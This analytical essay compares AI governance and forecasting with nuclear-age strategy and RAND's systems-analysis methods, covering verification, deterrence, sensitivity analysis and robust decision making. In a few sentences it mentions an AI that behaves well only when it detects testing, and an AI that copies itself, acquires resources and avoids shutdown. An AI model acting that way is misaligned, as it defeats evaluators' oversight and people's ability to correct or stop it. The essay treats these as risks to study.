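People compare AI with the nuclear age in two ways. Some compare the technologies and ask whether governments can control AI as they have controlled bombs and plutonium. Others compare the strategists, because those at RAND and those working on AI today have both had to give advice about events that nobody has experienced. One comparison can fail while the other holds, since people who study very different things, such as weather forecasters and economists, can be overconfident for the same reasons.

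### AI and the bomb as technologies

Most of the published argument concerns the technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the years when physicists first realised a bomb was possible, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety rules for nuclear power. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, as a model for AI. Most of those also stress the model's limits.

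One objection to the comparison is that private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) compares the heads of these companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each can make a decision that affects millions of people, but the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes an essay in which Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful general tool to the public. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

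AI is also useful for far more than war, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, as a result, companies would still race for profit if governments agreed to end their military competition, and armed forces would still press ahead if companies agreed to slow down. Copying makes restraint harder still. Eoin McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that much of AI is easy to replicate once someone has paid to invent it. Anyone with suitable computers can run a stolen model, whereas a country that steals the design of a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium.

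Inspectors would also struggle to decide what to count. The IAEA knows roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda explains that it is much harder to say how much computing power is dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too. The dangerous amount would probably also fall over time. Suppose a treaty covers training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each year better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability. After three years, a developer could train an AI that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations with only an eighth as many, and the treaty would not cover the training run.

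An AI breakthrough might even go unnoticed. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, yet some senior officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, thinks no comparable detector is likely to reveal the first superintelligent AI.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the test-ban talks of 1963 to show that better instruments do not settle disputes over verification. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered three. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, knowing that inspectors might also spy, rather than on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground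 tests. Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let monitors check them. Records detailed enough to expose cheating might also expose how a rival trains its AI, and better tools for analysing the records would make both more likely.

These are strong objections to copying nuclear institutions. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison is still useful as a source of concepts such as deterrence, as a warning about what failed, and as a way to make bold proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries that are behind in AI would probably respond the same way to a plan that locks in another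 country's lead.

Hatz holds that a difference between AI and nuclear weapons can itself be a lesson, because it shows which nuclear policies to avoid. This view makes the comparison almost impossible to refute. A stricter test is whether people can learn something from nuclear history that they would not have worked out from AI alone. They can work out that software is hard to inspect without studying the IAEA. The 1963 talks do better on this test, because an engineer who designs monitoring equipment might well assume that good enough equipment would produce a treaty.

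### Where Cold War ideas still apply

Some Cold War ideas apply directly, because AI is becoming part of nuclear strategy. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI will unavoidably affect nuclear forces. AI combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones can help armed forces track submarines, missiles and other targets that survive by moving or hiding. A country whose enemy can find its hidden missiles may lose its ability to launch a second strike, the danger that worried Wohlstetter in the 1950s. Rehman thinks AI may help forces hide just as much, for instance by faking satellite images or steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

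Bracken also expects technological advantages to be brief, because rivals copy them or invent something better. If he is right, fast copying would make it harder to keep AI from small groups, but it would also make the great powers' position more like the Cold War. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", partly because some arms agreements relied on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable, while the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. But if the lead disappeared within months, both sides would be vulnerable again.

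Rehman adds that strategists have written nothing about AI as deep as the theory of nuclear deterrence, so officials will learn much from the older work if they choose carefully. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends a modest borrowing, the confidence-building measures that Cold War rivals used to avoid accidental war. These include regular talks and could include agreements to keep people involved in early-warning systems. They require only that both sides fear an accident. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

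*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a weaker reason for relying on nuclear precedents, that people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence. These intuitions make an argument easier to follow, but they may be wrong even about the Cold War. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI experts are not experts on nuclear deterrence. Panda notes that nuclear specialists themselves still disagree about its main lessons. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

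### AI strategists and nuclear strategists

Whether AI strategists reason better than RAND's did depends on the conditions in which each group works, so it can't be inferred from the differences between a bomb and a language model.

| | Nuclear strategists | AI strategists |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on predictions | Satellites revealed missile numbers after a few years; no nuclear war tested the theories | Many forecasts of AI abilities come due within a year or two; forecasts of catastrophe do not |
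| Experiments | Weapons tests, exercises and war games | Repeated tests of existing AI systems, but none of future ones |
| Opponent | Mainly the Soviet government | Foreign governments, companies and possibly AI itself |
| Pace of change | Years between generations of weapons | Months between generations of models |
| Main funders | Armed services | Companies, foundations and governments |

AI forecasters can find some of their mistakes far sooner than Hitch could, but these are mainly mistakes about what AI can do rather than whether it will escape human control.

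Experiments are a larger advantage. Payne notes that earlier scholars had to theorise about how AI systems would reason in a nuclear crisis, whereas he could watch them do it. Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND could not put Soviet leaders through the same crisis repeatedly. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 tests, its true rate of dangerous behaviour is probably below 0.3 per cent, because at that rate it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record (0.997<sup>1,000</sup>).

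A clean test record covers only the model tested, in conditions like those of the test. Even in those conditions, a model that acts dangerously in 0.1 per cent of uses would do so 1,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day. A successor with new abilities may behave differently, and repeating the test on the old model another 10,000 times would not reveal how. Strategists care most about AI far more capable than any that exists, so their best evidence comes from systems unlike the ones that worry them. RAND's analysts had a similar problem when they used the Second World War to think about nuclear war.

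AI strategists may also face a new kind of opponent. Rehman argues that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Even the doomsday machine imagined during the Cold War was a simple device with no will of its own. Researchers can examine an AI far more closely than the CIA could examine the Politburo, but this helps less if the AI can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Analysts also can't learn what the Chinese government wants by studying AI, and on that question they are in roughly the same position as their predecessors were with Moscow.

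Because AI changes quickly, a bad forecast may look wrong within weeks, as Cotra's did in early 2026, whereas belief in the missile gap lasted about four years. But fast change also leaves less time to learn. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the superpowers took decades to develop their imperfect ways of managing nuclear risk, and that nobody has equivalents for AI more advanced than people. Hatz suspects that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

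RAND depended mainly on the Air Force for funding. AI research has more varied funders, so readers can at least compare work funded by people with different interests. But Eoin McNamara thinks AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. Foundations also have their own concerns. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' report and helped organise the meeting behind it, as the report discloses.

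Public money is scarce by comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson puts the budget of the American government's centre for AI standards at $10 million. RAND had more than $20 million in 1962, when a dollar bought about ten times as much. The two organisations do different work, but the gap suggests that the government now relies heavily on analysis that others pay for.

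### Choosing only the failures

A sceptic about AI forecasting can cite the missile gap, Paxson's turboprop bomber and the crossover point in Vietnam. Like Belfield's precedents, these cases do not show how often clever people go wrong or whether people do better without the numbers.

Suppose officials made 200 decisions with the help of a study and 200 similar decisions without one, and that 40 of the first group (20 per cent) and 70 of the second (35 per cent) turned out badly. A historian could still fill a book with accurate accounts of ten of the 40 failures, but the book would not show whether studies made decisions better or worse.

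Nobody has such counts for the Cold War, and the surviving record is probably skewed. Some of the work is still secret, RAND had reason to advertise its successes, and historians write more about lost wars than about sound decisions on interceptors. The successes include the wartime work on depth charges, the air-base study and the Pentagon analysts' 1967 warning that more troops would not defeat the enemy in Vietnam. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) also counts the absence of total war between the superpowers among the great successes of the twentieth century and gives deterrence a central part in it, though nobody can show that deterrence was the cause.

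People who fear AI also choose their precedents selectively. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a good warning against assuming that something is impossible, but it is little evidence of how often sceptics are wrong, because sceptics who turn out to be right seldom become famous for it.

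The same history can also support opposite policies. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to argue for threats of sabotage, while Frelinger and Mueller use it to argue for resilience. Ferguson, who sees parallels with the late 1950s and early 1960s, wants a détente based on AI arms control. Researchers also can't rerun the Cold War to see which policies mattered. In *Are you really in a race*, an essay on imaginary races, Belfield asks what would have happened if nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953. International control might have had a better chance, but the historical record can't show whether it would have.

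Pairs of analyses that started from similar information are better evidence than a list of failures. Three such pairs are Paxson's and Wohlstetter's bomber studies, the Army's and the Air Force's missile estimates, and MACV's and the Pentagon analysts' readings of the same casualty figures. In each pair one side came much closer to the truth, so a shortage of information cannot fully explain the other side's error. Three pairs are very few, and anyone choosing them now knows how they turned out. Researchers can choose pairs of AI forecasts before the outcomes are known, because forecasters who start from the same METR data have published different dates, some of them only a few years away.

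## Checks for models that cannot be tested against events

Analysts have several ways to look for faults in models of events that nobody has experienced, such as a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. These checks have caught mistakes, but there is little direct evidence that they lead to better decisions.

### Learning from old mistakes

In 1957 Kahn and his RAND colleague Irwin Mann wrote a paper on ten common pitfalls of systems analysis. A companion text, *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), describes their own lapse into "modelism", their term for using a model to answer questions it is not suited to. In their sample study, bombers flew through an outer air defence and then past local defences around each airfield. They calculated that the attackers would gain by regrouping the survivors between the two. But the safe space for regrouping existed only because the model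 treated the outer defence as a thin line. In reality there would be no gap, and bombers that waited to regroup would fly longer routes under fire.

Quade expanded the list to sixteen errors in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) and drew examples from his own experience. In one early study, the number of engines unexpectedly had a large effect on whether a bomber survived. When the team asked about adding engines, it learned that the designers had never specified a number. An artist had drawn as many as seemed right on each wing because he or she thought the diagrams did not look like aircraft without them, and the people gathering data had counted them.

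Another analyst used one of RAND's models to argue that bombers should attack in groups of 750 to 900. The model assumed that a defensive site would spread its fire evenly over all the attackers, which was reasonable for the groups of three to five bombers that RAND had studied but absurd for 900. In the model, if a site could score 30 hits, three bombers would take ten hits each, but 900 would take only one hit for every thirty aircraft, so almost none would be shot down.

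Quade was particularly worried about alternatives and questions that analysts never considered because everyone around them shared a belief. In 1952 a RAND team compared bombers with missiles without asking how many of each would survive an attack while still on the ground, and nobody the team briefed objected.

He remarked that these errors look too obvious for anyone to make even once, yet he still found them in actual studies eleven years after Kahn and Mann's paper. Twelve years later, *Beware the Pitfalls* (Majone and Quade, 1980) still offered advice on avoiding common errors.

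### Giving the rival the advantage

In an a fortiori argument, an analyst makes assumptions that favour the rival option and checks whether the preferred one still wins. In Kahn and Mann's example, a defender has $150 million to protect bombers on their airfields. The defender has already put $30 million each into area defences, local defences and shelters, and must decide how to spend the remaining $60 million. The table gives the share of the bomber force that survives.

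| Use of the last $60 million | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | 66% | 38% | 24% |
| Local defence | 58% | 28% | 7% |
| Local and area defence equally | 65% | 34% | 9% |
| Area defence | 68% | 32% | 8% |

Kahn and Mann preferred shelters. To answer people who thought these figures were too favourable to shelters, they repeated the calculation with shelters 10 per cent less effective and the defence each opponent preferred 10 per cent more effective. Shelters still beat local defence against every attack, so the argument for local defence failed even on its supporters' own assumptions. Area defence now did better than shelters against a small attack, by 70 per cent to 65, but still did far worse against a large one.

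When the argument fails in this way, Kahn and Mann advised finding the break-even point, the assumption under which two options tie. In the table, area defence saves 2 points more than shelters in a small attack and 16 points less in a large one. If these are the only possible attacks, the two options tie on average when the chance of a large attack is 2/18, or 11 per cent. Readers can then argue about whether the real chance is above or below that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

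The RAND analyst James Hodges thought that a fortiori arguments were one of the few sound uses for models that nobody can validate. His *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991) gives the example of Air Force supply models, which treated failures of aircraft parts as more predictable than decades of data showed. If a supply system that reacts quickly does better even in such a model, it should do better still when failures are harder to predict.

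A test that favors a weapon or safeguard can justify rejecting it but not adopting it. The combat simulation JANUS assumed that new weapons would work as advertised, so the Army could reject a weapon that did badly but had no reason to buy one just because it did well. Similarly, an AI company can reject a safeguard that fails against amateur attackers, but success against amateurs is weak evidence that the safeguard would stop experts.

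### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. Enthoven recommended carrying optimistic, pessimistic and best estimates through the calculation, and asking whether the result would be acceptable if all the pessimistic estimates were right. He admitted that this could greatly increase the work. For example, ten inputs with three values each give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations.

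Changing one input at a time takes only 21 runs but can miss the most dangerous cases. Suppose a bomber force can escape if either its radar or a satellite gives warning. Removing either one from the model makes no difference, but removing both destroys the force. Kahn's study of recovery from nuclear war had this gap because it never examined radiation, destruction and casualties together.

Analysts can also run a model thousands of times without changing the input that matters most. In the first version of the *AI 2027* model, the unchanged input was the rate at which successive doublings got shorter.

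### Net assessment

Andrew Marshall, one of the economists who described the criterion problem in 1951, ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. A net assessment compares two rivals' forces, habits, resources and weaknesses over many years. It is meant to diagnose the competition between them, not to choose weapons.

Watts, who worked for Marshall, gives a wartime example of how much the choice of measure matters. In November 1942 U-boats sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping. Blackett later recalled fears that such losses would prevent an invasion of Europe in 1943 or even 1944. But the danger also depended on how fast American shipyards built replacements, and Watts concludes that the Germans did not come close to cutting Britain's supply line.

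Marshall similarly compared Soviet military spending with the size of the economy that paid for it. He argued in the 1970s that the CIA was underestimating the burden, and in 1976 the agency raised its estimate from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent. The revision meant that the Soviet Union was paying far more than Americans had thought for the same number of missiles, which made it a weaker long-term rival.

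This is a good result for the method, but one case cannot show how often it works. Watts also says there is no formula for choosing the right measures, so every net assessment depends partly on its author's judgment.

### Choices that hold up in many futures

Quade used a farmer's problem to show how a search for the best option can leave out a good one. Corn gives the highest yield in wet weather, oats in moderate weather and wheat in dry weather, but each does badly in the other two. Cane never gives the highest yield but does fairly well in all three. An analyst who lists only the best crop for each kind of weather will omit cane, though a cautious farmer who cannot predict the weather may prefer it.

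Kahn and Mann found their shelter plan by looking for one that would work well against both small and large attacks. The best defence against a small attack would save 69.5 per cent of the force in a small attack but only 15.8 per cent in a large one. The best defence against a large attack would save 51.3 per cent in a small attack and 26.4 per cent in a large one. Their compromise would save 66.2 per cent in a small attack and 23.6 per cent in a large one, close to the best result in both cases.

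Computers later let analysts do this on a much larger scale. In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND proposed "exploratory modeling". He argued that when nobody can validate a model, analysts should run it under many different assumptions instead of looking for a single best prediction. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and the method became known as robust decision making. Analysts test a proposed policy in thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address those failures and test it again.

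An example with invented scores shows the steps. A government must decide how to regulate advanced AI. Dangerous systems may arrive in three years (fast) or fifteen (slow), and tests for dangerous abilities may or may not work. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same column.

| Policy | Fast, tests work | Fast, tests fail | Slow, tests work | Slow, tests fail | Largest regret |
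|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License all advanced AI now | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Wait and study | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| License once tests find danger | 70 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| The same, but license in two years anyway unless the tests prove reliable | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 25 |

The third policy does well except when progress is fast and the tests fail, because the government then never gets the signal to act. Adding a deadline fixes most of that weakness and lowers the policy's score only slightly when progress is slow. If the tests are equally likely to work or fail, the revised policy has the best average score for anyone who puts the chance of fast progress between about 27 and 67 per cent. Two officials could therefore disagree widely about timelines and still support the same law.

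A real study would also vary the scores, but it would still cover only the futures that someone had thought to include. Quade warned that preparing for every extreme can be wasteful, and that a force built for the worst case may provoke the enemy into building more. Water agencies in the American West have used robust decision making to find the conditions in which their plans would fail. Those plans run for decades, so it is too early to tell whether they will work better than ordinary ones.

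### Scored forecasts and adversarial collaboration

When a forecast has a date, anyone can compare it with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. Scores on many questions can separate skill from luck.

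In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found little relation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so readers could not use the scores to judge whose estimate for 2100 deserved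 more trust.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and look for evidence that would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring their estimates closer.

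One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent, sees a one-in-three chance of such a finding, and would raise her estimate to 30 per cent if it came. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15 per cent if there is no such finding, since ⅓ × 30 + ⅔ × 15 = 20. A sceptic who starts near zero may barely change his estimate either way. The groups expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

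Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, but they learned that much of their disagreement was about how soon AI might do humanity severe harm. Their estimates for the next thousand years were close, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance of such harm and the worried group 40 per cent.

### Outside review

Stating assumptions helps only if someone examines them. *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking* (Brewer, 1975) found that model users did not know how experts had produced the information in the models, and that the experts took little responsibility for how others used it. Brewer called for better documentation and professional standards. Outside critics of the *AI 2027* model and evaluators now inside AI companies have done some of this checking for AI.

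Quade opposed making every contractor use one official model, partly because contractors would then design weapons to do well in the model. He quoted Hitch's comparison with yacht racing, in which a handicapping formula lets very different boats compete. Some owners build freakish yachts good for little except beating the formula. A government that judged every AI system by one fixed test would similarly tempt developers to design systems to do well on the test.

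### Missing variables and ignored warnings

Changing the numbers in a model cannot reveal what the model leaves out. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley 2017) cites Watts's finding that 80 to 90 per cent of the pilots shot down in Korea and Vietnam did not see their attackers until it was too late. An analyst whose simulation included only the aircraft, radars and missiles could try a thousand radar ranges without learning that what mattered most was whether the pilot noticed the other aircraft. Hodges similarly argues that an analyst can safely check an a fortiori argument by changing a model's numbers only if nothing else in the model is wrong.

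War games can reveal some omissions in a model, because players may try something the designers never considered. But umpires decide what happens next, and their rules may leave out the same things as the model.

Even a sound analysis may not decide the outcome. In *Uses and Limitations of Systems Analysis*, Whitehead (1967) followed Pentagon decisions about an aircraft carrier's engines and a fleet of supply ships, and studied how officials used analysis in bargaining. He argued that analysis could provoke resistance as well as improve a decision. Hanley writes that competing interests, divided responsibilities and the budget timetable kept the Pentagon from ever fully following the principles on which Enthoven founded the Systems Analysis office. The office's 1967 warning about sending more troops to Vietnam was well argued, but McNamara still settled for a compromise.

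Officials can make a warning harder to ignore by agreeing in advance on what they will do if it comes, as in the AI law that takes effect after two years unless the tests prove reliable. They could still repeal the law before the deadline, but they would have to do it openly.
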